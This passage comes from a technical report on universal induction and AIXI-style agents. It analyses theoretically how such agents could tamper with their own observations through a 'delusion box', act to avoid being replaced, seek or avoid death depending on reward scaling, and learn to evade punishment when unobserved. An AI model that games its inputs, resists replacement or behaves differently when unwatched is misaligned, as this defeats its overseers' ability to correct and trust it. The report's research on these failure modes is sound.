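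In a world of fair coin tosses, the agent can expect about 50 correct predictions in 100 turns without the box. If it programs the box to output only 0s and then predicts 0 every time, it gets nearly 100 right. Even an agent that is unsure whether the box works should try it. If the box works with probability P and trying it has no downside, the expected number of correct predictions is 50 + 50P, which is more than 50 for any positive P.

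Ring and Orseau argue that the agent will use the box in more structured worlds too. They treat each possible environment as a deterministic program, so the earlier limit on errors applies, and the agent makes at most about −log w errors while learning an environment of prior weight w. Together, the environments that contain a delusion box have more weight than the true environment, which is only one of them. If their total weight is 2⁻²⁰ and the true environment has weight 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, the agent makes about 20 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, but might make about 500 while learning how the whole world works. Once it believes in the box, it can avoid the remaining errors by using the box to replace its observations with predictable ones.

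They present these claims as "statements" supported by "arguments", not as theorems. The argument assumes that the agent has already explored enough to give the box a high probability, although an agent that loses points for every surprise has little reason to explore. It also assumes that the agent would still make errors predicting the outside world, since an agent that has already learned a deterministic world perfectly gains nothing from the box. The general conclusion still seems right, because most interesting worlds are hard to predict and, under the equations, an agent scores no higher for predicting a hard world than an easy one.

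The box harms a prediction-seeking agent more than a reward-seeking one. An agent that receives a reward alongside its other observations can rewrite just the reward and keep observing the world. A prediction-seeking agent has to predict everything it observes, so it must replace everything it cannot already predict.

### When the agent can die

In a second version, the agent's program is part of the world, and the world can read and change it. In a simple case from Ring and Orseau, the world can replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always lets observations through the box unchanged. After the replacement, the observations again come from the outside world, which is hard to predict, and the predictions start to fail. An agent with full knowledge of its environment therefore behaves much like one whose only aim is to survive.

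A learning agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". It needs information about the outside world to avoid threats, but it can get that information only through observations that it may fail to predict.

Suppose the agent looks 1,000 turns ahead in the world of fair coin tosses. If it were replaced soon, it would lose about 500 correct predictions. If it switched off the box for ten turns to look outside, it would lose about five. Looking is worthwhile if it removes a 2% risk of replacement, which saves about ten correct predictions, but not if it removes a 0.5% risk, which saves only 2.5. But the agent has to estimate this risk while the box is hiding the evidence, so it may stay inside even when the danger outside is growing. Ring and Orseau think such an agent would probably find the box "quite appealing".

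### Learning only about the actions one takes

An acting predictor updates its hypotheses only on the results of the actions it took. Therefore, if two hypotheses agree about action a but disagree about action b, their relative weights stay the same as long as the agent chooses a.

The convergence theorem still holds in a restricted form, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) state in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. If an agent follows a fixed policy, then with probability 1 its predictions approach the true probabilities along the history that this policy produces. The theorem does not cover histories that another policy would have produced.

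As the earlier discussion of universal machines explained, a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever testing a false belief. An agent that seeks only correct predictions can get stuck even with a sensible prior. Suppose it can look through either of two windows on each turn. It knows that the left one always shows 0. The right one also shows the same bit every time, but the agent gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. Over 100 turns, it expects 100 correct predictions from the left window and 99.5 from the right. It therefore always looks left and never learns which bit the right window shows, though one look would be enough to find out.

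AIXI explores when it thinks that what it learns may lead to higher rewards. The prediction-seeking agent values knowledge only if it leads to fewer errors later, and it cannot reduce its errors further once it has a source of perfectly predictable observations. Its loss falls to zero while most of its world remains unknown to it, so its low loss is poor evidence that it understands anything.

### Agents that seek knowledge

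*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent with nearly the opposite goal and places it "halfway between Solomonoff Induction and AIXI". Like AIXI, the agent acts, but it needs no external reward. It aims to explore its world as thoroughly as possible. In the version that Ring and Orseau use, the agent tries to make ρ(h), the prior probability of its whole history, as small as possible by the end of its horizon. In a deterministic world, this means ruling out as many hypotheses as possible.

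A knowledge-seeking agent gains no knowledge from the delusion box. It wrote the box's program itself, so it already knows what the box will output, and seeing that output rules nothing out. Ring and Orseau compare this agent with three other kinds, including agents that seek rewards and agents that seek a fixed goal, and find that only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. They conclude that it may be the best suited for building an artificial general intelligence. This conclusion goes well beyond their argument, because an agent that wants to learn everything about its world need not be useful or safe to the people in it.

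The original agent also fails in random worlds. Each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the history, so an agent whose goal is to make this probability small can keep watching tosses indefinitely. In MIRI's 2013 interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that the agent may "stare at a detuned TV screen forever" and added that one could well regard this as self-delusion.

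In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repaired the definition by changing the agent's goal to maximizing its expected information gain, which is how much it expects an observation to shift the weights of its hypotheses. For a single observation, this equals the entropy of the agent's prediction minus the average entropy that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true.

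The table applies this to a coin the agent knows is fair and to the coin from the start of the report, which is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.9.

| Coin | Entropy of the next toss (bits) | Average entropy if the agent knew the coin (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Fair or biased, equal weights | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

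The original agent prefers the fair coin because its tosses have higher entropy. The repaired agent prefers the unknown coin but loses interest as it becomes sure which coin it has. A prediction-seeking agent would also start with the unknown coin, since it expects to be right 70% of the time, but it would keep watching if the coin turned out to be biased. The middle column is zero in deterministic worlds, so the two knowledge-seeking agents have the same goal there, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. However, Leike and Hutter add that the agent may fail to seek knowledge even in a deterministic world if some hypotheses can stop producing output and the agent does not normalise its probabilities.

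Orseau and colleagues prove that the repaired agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which the prediction-seeking agent could not do. They also show that the repaired agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn.

Thorough exploration can be dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider reward-seeking agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every computable environment. Under an assumption about the environment, they prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated. To be sure of finding the best behaviour, the agent has to keep trying actions with unknown results, and eventually one of them does lasting harm. The window example shows the opposite problem, in which an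 agent explores too little and stays ignorant.

### The dark-room problem

Critics have raised a version of the delusion-box argument against the free-energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The theory holds that all organisms act to minimize an upper limit on their surprise, which is the log loss of the organism's model on its sensations. Critics object that an organism with this aim should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, whereas animals play and explore.

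Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem*, discuss the objection through a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, as the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the organism's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room minimizes the entropy of the sensations alone, H(s), but the free-energy principle concerns surprise given a model m, written H(s | m). An animal whose model predicts a rich and changing environment will find a dark room very surprising, and will leave. Animals that live in caves have evolved to expect the dark.

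Suppose an animal's model assigns a 90% probability to seeing light at any given moment. The animal's surprise averages 0.47 bits per moment in surroundings that match the model, but it is 3.32 bits at every moment in a dark room, so the animal does better outside.

This reply works only if the expectation of light stays fixed. An agent with a universal prior would soon learn that the room is dark. If its prior gives endless darkness a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, its total loss in the room is at most 10 bits, however long it stays. Outside, where light and darkness alternate unpredictably, its loss reaches 10 bits in about 22 moments and keeps growing. The dark room is therefore a problem for an agent that uses Solomonoff induction and wants to be right, even if it is not one for animals.

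Animals leave dark rooms because evolution has built in expectations that experience does not erase. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as examples of these prior beliefs. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* uses the term "prior preferences" and treats agents with and without them as separate cases. A belief that an animal acts to make true, and keeps even when its sensations contradict it, functions as a goal. On this reading, the theory explains why animals leave by adding something to accurate prediction.

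Thornton, as the information theorist, raises the related worry that if any model is allowed, almost any behaviour counts as reducing surprise. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. One expects images with a fine texture and wanders through the building until it finds a tartan flag to look at. Another, which has a human-like model of the world, flees when it sees a pink elephant on the pitch. Friston answers that selection narrows the choice, since for any given environment one model has the lowest average surprise. Clark, as the philosopher, sums up without claiming that the three agree. He accepts that staying in the dark does not attract creatures like us, but doubts that minimizing surprise accounts for every important feature of the mind.

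In *Controlled optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) answered Sun and Firestone's new statement of the problem. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has also restated the objection, and a review of the book *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* defends the theory against him with much the same reply as Friston's, that surprise is always relative to a model. This reply shows that the theory is consistent, but leaves open whether prediction alone could motivate an animal.

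### Language models that predict themselves

A recent proposal applies similar ideas to language models. A model's output becomes part of its next input and can affect the world through software tools, so a model's prediction about what it will do can make itself true. On this view, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. A goal is an outcome that the model expects and that depends on such actions, and no separate reward is necessary. The proposal still lacks a full mathematical model and a way to determine which of many self-fulfilling predictions a language model will adopt, a question that had no single answer in the bank-run example either.

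Predicting one's own output is different from trying to make it predictable. Suppose a language model has learned from sequences of fair coin tosses and generates new ones by sampling from its own predictions. It prints 0s and 1s equally often, with a log loss of 1 bit per symbol. A prediction-seeking agent in the same position would print only 0s. Ordinary training on fixed text rewards the model for matching the text, so it gives no direct reason to expect the model to make its output more predictable. Further training in which the model's outputs affect its later inputs and its score could change this.

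An agent can also predict its own actions to pursue another goal. Catt and colleagues define Self-AIXI, which keeps one Bayesian mixture over environments and another over policies that might describe its own behaviour. Each turn, it uses both to estimate each action's future reward, assuming that it will later act as it predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. They prove that its expected performance approaches AIXI's under some assumptions, one of which they only conjecture holds in ordinary cases. In their experiments with computable approximations, the self-predicting agent did better than the planning agent in three environments and equally well in two. Self-AIXI gets better at predicting its own actions as it learns, but it chooses them for their reward, so it gains nothing by making its observations easier to predict.

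## What goals defined on observations leave out

Suppose one program simulates a world that contains a sealed box with a diamond inside, and another simulates the same world with the box empty. Nothing the agent can do will open the box or reveal its contents, so both programs send the agent the same observations forever. After the observations x, Bayes' rule gives

(weight of the diamond program) / (weight of the empty program) = w₁ · ν(x) / (w₂ · ν(x)) = w₁/w₂,

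where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights and ν(x) is the probability that both programs give to x. If the diamond takes 3 extra bits to describe, the empty program has 8 times the weight at the start and still has 8 times the weight after a billion observations. Counting only these two programs, the agent gives the diamond a probability of 1/9 forever.

The convergence theorem does not help, because it concerns only observations. Two agents with different universal machines will come to agree about what they will see but may disagree forever about the diamond. The disagreement does not appear if we write the prior as a mixture over semimeasures, because a semimeasure gives probabilities only to observation sequences, and both programs define the same semimeasure.

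A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and the agent chooses the actions with the highest expected utility. If the outcomes are observation sequences, any given course of action has the same expected utility under both programs, so no utility function of this kind can assign a higher value to the world with the diamond.

This matters when the agent can affect the box. Suppose that pressing a button shows the agent a picture worth 1 unit of utility and silently destroys whatever is in the box. An agent that values only observations presses it. An agent that also values the diamond at 10 units, and assigns a probability of 1/9 to its being in the box, expects to lose 1.11 units in exchange for the picture's 1, so it refuses. If the diamond took 10 extra bits to describe instead of 3, the expected loss would be about 0.01 units and the agent would press. The choice depends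 on the prior probability of the diamond, which no observation will correct.

### Utility computed on a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then evaluates the state of the world in that model. He compares this with his concern for his dogs, who are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he wants them to be well whether or not he can see them.

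Hibbard's agent picks the single most probable program q, given its history h. The utility of the history is then

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where the sum runs over the possible histories z of the program's internal states.

In one of his examples, the environment has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. At each step, v takes the old value of r, and r takes the old value of s. The new s is "yes" if exactly one of the old r and v was "yes", except that 1% of the time the result is reversed. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses, which is a simple form of the delusion box.

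The agent first has to discover that r exists. During a training period, it sees s and v go through a repeating pattern of seven steps. Two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to represent a seven-step pattern. When the agent blocks its view for a few steps, the pattern usually resumes as if it had continued in the meantime. The shortest model that explains these observations has a third variable, and Hibbard argues that the agent will very probably find this model. The designer's instruction to match "the variable that is not observed" then refers to r.

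An agent that keeps watching always knows r, because r repeats the value that s had one step earlier. If it blocks its view, it has to calculate r from old observations, and the 1% exceptions gradually make the calculation less reliable. After 70 steps without looking, its best guess is right only about 72% of the time. The agent therefore has a reason to leave its view open that an agent wanting only pleasing observations lacks. Hibbard notes that this reason disappears in a deterministic environment that the agent has learned completely.

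The example works because r affects what the agent sees later, while the diamond never does. Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable model, so a 3-bit advantage for the empty box would lead it to treat the box as certainly empty and press the button.

Mennen (2012), in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a forum post, keeps all the programs. He reasons that the program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so utility should be a function of both. The value of a series of actions is then

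Σ 2^(−length(q)) · U(q, actions),

where the sum runs over every program q that fits the observations so far. The function U can examine anything that q computes, including the inside of the box. This agent gives the diamond its full weight of 1/9 and leaves the button alone.

Such general goals need some restriction, because otherwise a best policy may not exist. In Mennen's example, an agent gets a utility of 1 − 1/n if it first takes a certain action on turn n. Waiting one more turn always gives slightly more utility, but waiting forever gives none. Mennen excludes such cases by requiring that U change little if only actions in the distant future change.

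*Save the princess*, a post on the same forum, proves that for any utility function on programs, there is a utility function on histories that leads to the same choices. The value of a history is the average of U over the programs, weighted by their probabilities given that history. In the button example, a history in which the agent never presses is worth 10/9 and one in which it presses is worth 1. This works because a history includes the agent's actions as well as its observations.

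A goal defined on histories can reproduce the right behaviour, but to write it down the designer would have to know the programs' weights, which no program can compute exactly. A designer who assigns values to histories by hand has to foresee every way each history could come about. In the post's example, designers want a heroic rescue and get an agent that saves a princess by playing Super Mario.

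*Save the princess* also argues that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not build a delusion box. Its proof leaves most of the problem unsolved, because it assumes that the designers have already identified every program in which such a box is possible and assigned no value to using it there.

### Finding the diamond inside a program

Running a program changes bits on the machine's work tape, but none of these bits is labelled "diamond". Suppose the diamond program records the contents of the box in cell 57, with 1 for a diamond and 0 for nothing. Another program might run the same simulation with every bit of its memory flipped, and flip the bits back before printing. A utility function that checks for a 1 in cell 57 would detect the diamond in the first program but miss it in the second. Other programs might simulate carbon atoms, or fields in which atoms appear only as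 patterns. Mennen's U has to recognise a diamond in all of these programs.

Hibbard's solution is to give the agent specifications, such as descriptions and pictures, and have it look for matching structures in its learned model. To pursue the goal that John Smith is healthy, the agent would have to find both Smith and his health in its model. Hibbard leaves the matching method to other research and admits that a specification may match nothing, or several things. He expects the approach to work for agents in the physical world, where designers already know roughly what exists, but considers it impossible in environments they know nothing about.

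People kept their concept of a diamond when they learned that diamonds are made of carbon. But people developed their scientific theories themselves, starting from familiar objects, whereas the shortest program that fits an agent's observations may have a structure that no person would recognise.

The shortest program that predicts an agent's observations may leave out the inside of a sealed box, since nothing there affects the program's output. The Solomonoff prior, M, weights programs that make the same predictions only by their length. A program that applies the same laws of physics everywhere can be shorter than one that adds an exception for sealed boxes, so M may well favour a program that simulates the whole world, including the inside of the box.

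The speed prior S_Kt adds one bit to a program's length for each doubling of its running time. Suppose that a program runs 2⁴⁰ times faster if it leaves out everything the agent will never see, and that the instructions for leaving it out take 30 bits. M then gives the complete world 2³⁰ times as much weight as the incomplete one, while S_Kt gives the incomplete world 2¹⁰ times as much weight as the complete one. Two agents that make the same predictions could therefore disagree about whether the unseen parts of the world exist.

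A commenter on *Save the princess* grants that Mennen's method works if one takes the theory of AIXI literally, with an uncomputable agent in a computable environment. But if the real environment needs at least as much computation as the agent, the commenter objects, the mixture contains no exact simulation of it. The agent then applies U only to approximations that have kept their weight by predicting observations well. An approximation could predict every camera image correctly while being wrong about everything outside the cameras' view.

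This objection is hard to answer within the theory. The regret bound holds even when no hypothesis is true, but it limits only the log loss on observations. There is no similar bound on errors about the value of unobserved things.

### Is there a world beyond the observations?

All these difficulties assume that there is a fact about what the box contains. The theory in *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) does not start from such facts. Müller takes "What will I see next?" as the basic question. He describes an observer at any moment by a finite string of bits, x, which contains all the observer's memories and current observations, conscious or not. The chance of each possible next bit is its probability given x under normalised Solomonoff induction. Müller assumes no external world that produces these bits. He also treats the probabilities as real chances that do not depend on what the observer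 believes. For example, an insect walking over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall, even if it cannot form expectations.

Müller is partly motivated by cases in which a full description of the world does not seem to settle what a person will experience. Some cosmological theories imply that random fluctuations produce huge numbers of "Boltzmann brains", which briefly have the same memories as an ordinary person. It is unclear whether someone should expect to turn out to be one of these brains and suddenly see something very strange. In Müller's theory, the ordinary person and the copies are in the same state, so they have the same chances of each possible next experience. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) concludes that what they should expect cannot depend on whether a planet or high-entropy radiation "actually" surrounds them.

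Müller argues that something like an external world emerges from the universal prior. The prior favours compressible sequences, so in the long run observers should see regularities that look like a world with simple, computable, probabilistic laws. He treats a result as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine.

By that standard, the theory makes no prediction about the diamond, since the relative weight of the two programs depends on the machine. But the standard also weakens the theory's answer to its own basic question. Müller accepts that a suitable machine can give the next bit almost any probability, so only long-run results are independent of the choice of machine. He compares this to the move from definite predictions to probabilities in quantum theory. The loss seems greater here, because physicists can test a stated probability of 50% with a few thousand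 measurements, whereas a theory that allows almost any probability for the next observation excludes very little over a short period.

The theory also assumes that observers never forget, because each new state contains the whole of the previous one. Müller calls this a deficiency, and the version he and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen discuss in 2026 still has it.

McQueen and Müller (2026) set out their disagreement in *Realism about the external world*. One is a realist, who believes that everyone inhabits an external physical world governed by the laws of physics. Materialists and dualists both accept this view, and several interpretations of quantum mechanics imply it. The other author defends Müller's theory, in which a person at any moment is a pattern that no external world contains. The pattern includes the details of craters on the far side of the Moon only if the person has seen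 them, for example in a photograph.

For a realist, the diamond program and the empty program describe different worlds, even if nobody can ever find out which is real. The main reason to care about the difference is that people want things they will never observe. Parents who buy life insurance, for example, want their children to have money after the parents die. Müller's theory also applies to other observers, so a defender could value what the children will experience, but that goal also goes beyond the parents' own observations.

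The success of universal prediction does not favour either side, because both expect the same observations. An agent that only states probabilities loses nothing if its hypotheses describe only observations. But an agent that cares about unobserved things needs beliefs about them, and when two hypotheses agree on all observations, only its prior can favour one over the other.

### When the observations stop

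Some programs in the mixture stop printing, so M leaves part of the probability unassigned. An agent with goals has to interpret this missing probability. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) treat it as the chance that the agent dies, since an agent that receives no further observations takes no further actions. On the toy machine, 4/30 of the probability is unassigned after a 0, so the agent would give itself a 13% chance of dying before the next bit.

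Martin and colleagues prove that, for a reward-maximising agent, treating missing probability as the chance of death is equivalent to adding a death state in which every later reward is 0. The agent's attitude to death therefore depends on whether its rewards are above or below 0. If it can either receive 0.5 per turn by staying alive or die at once, it stays alive. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, staying alive brings −0.5 per turn while death still brings 0, so the agent chooses to die. When no probability is missing, adding the same number to every reward normally does not change an agent's choices.

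Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could serve as a safety device, because an agent that received them would destroy itself once it became able to. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in its own way.

A learning agent also becomes overconfident by surviving. Suppose the true environment has a 1% risk of death on every turn, and the mixture also contains a safe but otherwise identical version. Each turn the agent survives multiplies the weight of the risky version, relative to the safe one, by 0.99. After 1,000 turns, this ratio has fallen to about 1/23,000 of its starting value, although the risk on the next turn is still 1%. Only about one agent in 23,000 survives that long, and the others can't update on their deaths. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk from the actions it actually takes approaches zero.

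The result does not extend to actions the agent avoids. If the agent never jumps off a cliff, the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that jumping is harmless keep the same relative weight, like the two programs for the box. The agent could test them by jumping, but it could learn the answer only if jumping were harmless.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) say they know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop printing when agents die. A program might instead stop because it is a defective predictor. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation. On the toy machine, the probability of a 1 after a 0 then lies between 9/30 and 13/30. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility across all probability distributions that fit these limits. The Choquet integral,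 a way of averaging when probabilities are not additive, gives this worst-case value.

Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward on turn t counts for 2^(−t) of its face value. If ending means death, always taking the risky action is worth

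Σ 2^(−t) · 2^(−t) · 2 = 2/3.

If ending means ignorance, the worst possible continuation still gives a reward of 1 per turn, because this environment has no lower reward. The value is then

Σ 2^(−t) · [2^(−t) · 2 + (1 − 2^(−t)) · 1] = 4/3.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | Safe |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 | Risky |
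| Ignored, by normalising | 1 | 2 | Risky |

If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would bring no reward, and the first two rows would match. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for all environments whose rewards are never negative and include 0. Treating the missing probability as ignorance also removes the dependence on the reward scale, because subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the worst case by 1 too. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation brings −1 per turn, so the agent has no reason to seek it.

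However, Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. An agent could instead normalise its probabilities. Müller does this, so his observers never reach a last observation.

Wyeth and Hutter also let designers assign any value to a history that ends. This removes the assumption that death is worth 0, but the value still doesn't depend on what happens after the last observation. A program that has printed its last bit may stop, or it may go on computing forever with the diamond still in its memory. Someone who cares about the diamond would value these outcomes differently, but a utility function on histories gives them the same value.

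## Predictors that are part of the world they predict

Solomonoff induction places the predictor outside the world it predicts, with only the observation sequence passing between them. A real predictor is a computer or a brain, made of the same matter as the things it observes. It gives off heat, takes time to think and can break. Soares calls the problem of predicting from inside the world "naturalized induction".

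The predictor also has to be larger than its environment, because the theory assumes that the environment is one of the programs M averages over. Since M is uncomputable, none of these programs can simulate a world that computes M's predictions. This doesn't matter if the predictor's calculations don't affect what it sees, because the convergence theorem requires only that the observations have a computable source. But a device that computed M's predictions could show the predictor the diagonal sequence against M, so the theorem gives no guarantee in a world where such a device can choose what the predictor sees.

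### Why limits on size do not help

A computable predictor can consider only programs of limited length that take at most t steps between observations. Its own calculation takes more than t steps, so none of its hypotheses can simulate a world that contains it. Soares concludes that such a predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

Raising the step limit does not enable the predictor's hypotheses to include its own world. With 40-bit programs and a limit of a million steps each, the predictor needs about 10¹⁸ steps per observation. Raising the limit to 10¹⁸ steps to accommodate that computation increases the predictor's own requirement to about 10³⁰ steps.

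This argument rules out simulating the predictor's world in full, but the predictions could still be good, just as people can forecast the weather without simulating every air molecule. The predictor keeps its regret bound but loses the guarantee of convergence, which assumed that the true environment was one of its hypotheses. This loss matters most when the observations depend on the predictor's own calculations.

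Soares gives an example in which the result depends on how much an agent computes as well as on what it finally does. A box holds ten prizes, and the agent may take one. It could instead crack the box open and take all ten, but finding out how requires an enormous calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. In Hutter's framework, only the chosen action affects the environment, so two agents that choose the same action get the same result even if one of them overheats.

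Solomonoff's prediction problem specifies a set of environments, a way of scoring predictors and a distribution over the environments. Soares argues that all three are open questions for an embedded predictor:

- **Which worlds to consider.** Almost no computable worlds contain the predictor in question, so it would be strange to test it against all of them. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a world to contain a given algorithm. The set must also include the real world. Current physics seems computable to any finite precision, but physics once looked Newtonian, and a good predictor should be able to discover that its designers were wrong.
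- **How to score.** An embedded predictor could build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict. Log loss on a fixed observation sequence does not settle whether either should count as success.
- **Which distribution to use.** It should favour simple worlds, but a measure of simplicity depends on what kind of object a possible world is.

### Damage to the predictor

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob Bensinger argues that a predictor of this kind will misjudge damage to its own hardware. His recurring example is an agent that might drop an anvil on the computer that runs it. AIXI can learn to predict a sensor pointed at its own memory chips. But it always assumes that the same calculation will produce its future actions from its present memories, and none of its hypotheses allows a blow to the chips to change that calculation. It may therefore expect to keep observing and choosing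 after the anvil lands.

The defender first suggests that the programmers train the agent by lowering its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil. Bensinger replies that this teaches the agent what its trainers will punish rather than what is dangerous. The agent may notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and then test what happens when nobody is there.

The defender also suggests adding a special symbol for death, or programs that halt. M already includes programs that stop printing, but Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces the agent's history and then stops needs an instruction to stop, so some program that carries on will be shorter. The defender answers that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor expects 2 and then perhaps endless 0s, although it has never seen a 0. Bensinger accepts this case but doubts that an agent's complicated history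 would show such a simple pattern leading up to its jump off a cliff.

This objection depends on what the shortest program computes. Suppose it simulates the laboratory, including the agent's camera, and prints whatever the camera's sensor records. When the simulated anvil crushes the sensor, the program prints what a crushed sensor records, perhaps a long run of 0s. A program that continued to print an undisturbed picture would need an exception for the anvil, which would make it longer. Bensinger's argument is stronger against programs that describe the agent's experience without describing the camera.

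Defenders of AIXI add that its hypotheses already cover many kinds of damage. In one computable environment, the command that moves the left arm starts moving the right arm at turn 718. Another might send a blank image and the lowest possible reward forever after an accident, which is much like death for an agent that seeks reward. The defenders also point out that any agent that learns by trial and error can make a fatal mistake the first time, and that evolution, rather than experience, gave people some of their fears.

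Bensinger replies that people also learn from what happens to others. Someone who sees a falling rock kill another person concludes that falling rocks are dangerous to people in general, including themselves. AIXI can learn what rocks do to people, but it cannot class itself with them because its hypotheses do not include AIXI. The time-limited version of AIXI is also missing from its own hypotheses, because it is too large to be one of them. If two identical agents of this kind met, neither could fully understand the other.

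The defender's best remaining point is that the mixture contains every computable predictor, including ones that model themselves as having bodies. If those predict better, they will gain weight. Bensinger answers that each has simpler rivals that match its past predictions but predict something different after the anvil falls. Data from before the fall cannot distinguish them, so the outcome depends on their prior weights.

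Another reply comes from updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent following this theory treats its decision procedure as a mathematical function and considers what would happen in each possible world if the function had a certain output. Just as the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem means that no computer searching for a counterexample will find one, the function's output constrains every machine that computes it. An agent that drops the anvil loses a machine through which its later outputs could affect the world, which is bad for most goals. Supporters argue that this reasoning needs no separate rule linking experiences to hardware.

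The reply deals well with the anvil if the agent can do the reasoning. But the agent still needs a prior over worlds, a way to recognise its own function inside them, and a way to estimate the results of calculations it cannot finish. The theory as usually stated also fixes the form of the agent's inputs, so it does not explain how the agent should interpret a newly added sensor.

Bensinger proposes replacing AIXI's fixed rule, that an observation is whatever the program prints, with hypotheses that the agent can revise. Each would describe a world and a "bridge" from physical events in that world to the agent's experiences. He has no algorithm for this, and he accepts that a worked-out version might have its own flaws.

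### The cost of finding the observer

Some of the programs in Solomonoff induction already contain something like a bridge. To predict observations, a program that simulates a whole world also needs a rule that finds one observer's data in the simulation and prints them. If the laws of the world take 1,000 bits and the rule takes 300, the program has 1,300 bits and a prior weight of 2⁻¹³⁰⁰. A 300-bit rule can pick out one location among 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

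| Hypothesis | Laws (bits) | Location rule (bits) | Total (bits) | Weight relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 1,000 | 300 | 1,300 | 1 |
| Second world | 1,100 | 150 | 1,250 | 2⁵⁰ |
| A million patternless bits, copied out | none | none | about 1,000,000 | about 2⁻⁹⁹⁸⁷⁰⁰ |

If the first two programs both predict the observations, M gives more weight to the second world, although its laws are more complicated. A universe with short laws can get less weight because it is so large that locating any observer in it takes many bits. The last row shows why M might describe a world instead of just listing the observations. If a world can produce a million bits that otherwise look random, a program that simulates it is far shorter than one that lists them.

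The number of bits needed to locate an observer also affects which observer the agent expects to be. Suppose two people in the first world have had identical observations, but the rule that finds one takes 300 bits and the rule that finds the other takes 310. Counting only these rules, M gives the first person's next observation 1,024 times as much weight as the second's. Some writers have developed this into a general theory of self-location called UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption"), which Wei Dai proposed in the late 1990s and later rejected.

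UDASSA works even with infinitely many observers, who cannot all have the same positive probability. It may also explain why an ordinary person should not expect to be one of the Boltzmann brains described earlier. Suppose a copy of *Hamlet* sits on a pedestal beside a library of every possible book, which also contains *Hamlet*. "The book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than any directions to the right shelf. If locating a random brain also takes a long description, even a huge number of them may have little total weight.

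The same reasoning can be hard to believe in small cases. Suppose an experimenter puts two identical people in rooms 1 and 2, and the rule that finds room 2 is two bits longer than the rule that finds room 1. Each person gives a probability of 0.8 to being in room 1, though it is hard to see why a shorter rule for finding a room should make anyone more likely to be there. Each should accept a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, because its expected value is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = $10. But if both accept, they lose $40 between them every time.

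Other conclusions depend on the location rule. Suppose that a history in which 200 billion people ever live and one in which 200 trillion do take equally long to describe. If the rule locates a person by picking a name from a list of everyone, it takes about ten more bits in the longer history, which makes the shorter history about 1,000 times as likely. This is a version of the "doomsday argument", which concludes that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. If the rule instead counts people from the beginning, finding the 100-billionth person takes about 37 bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. Adding later generations does not change this number of bits, so the doomsday conclusion no longer follows.

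A rule that locates a simulated person by picking out atoms gives twice as much weight to a computer with wires two atoms thick as to one with wires one atom thick, while a rule that picks out whole computers gives both the same weight. Nobody knows which kind of rule is shorter on a universal machine, and the answer may differ between machines.

Dividing a program into laws and location assumes that no bits serve both purposes. A program could, for example, use the text of its laws as coordinates in the world they produce, and its length would then no longer be the sum of two separate parts. It still seems true that simple laws alone do not make a program short, which matters for hypotheses whose inhabitants exploit the need for extra bits to specify a location. Precise odds about who one is are much less trustworthy.

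### Reflective oracles

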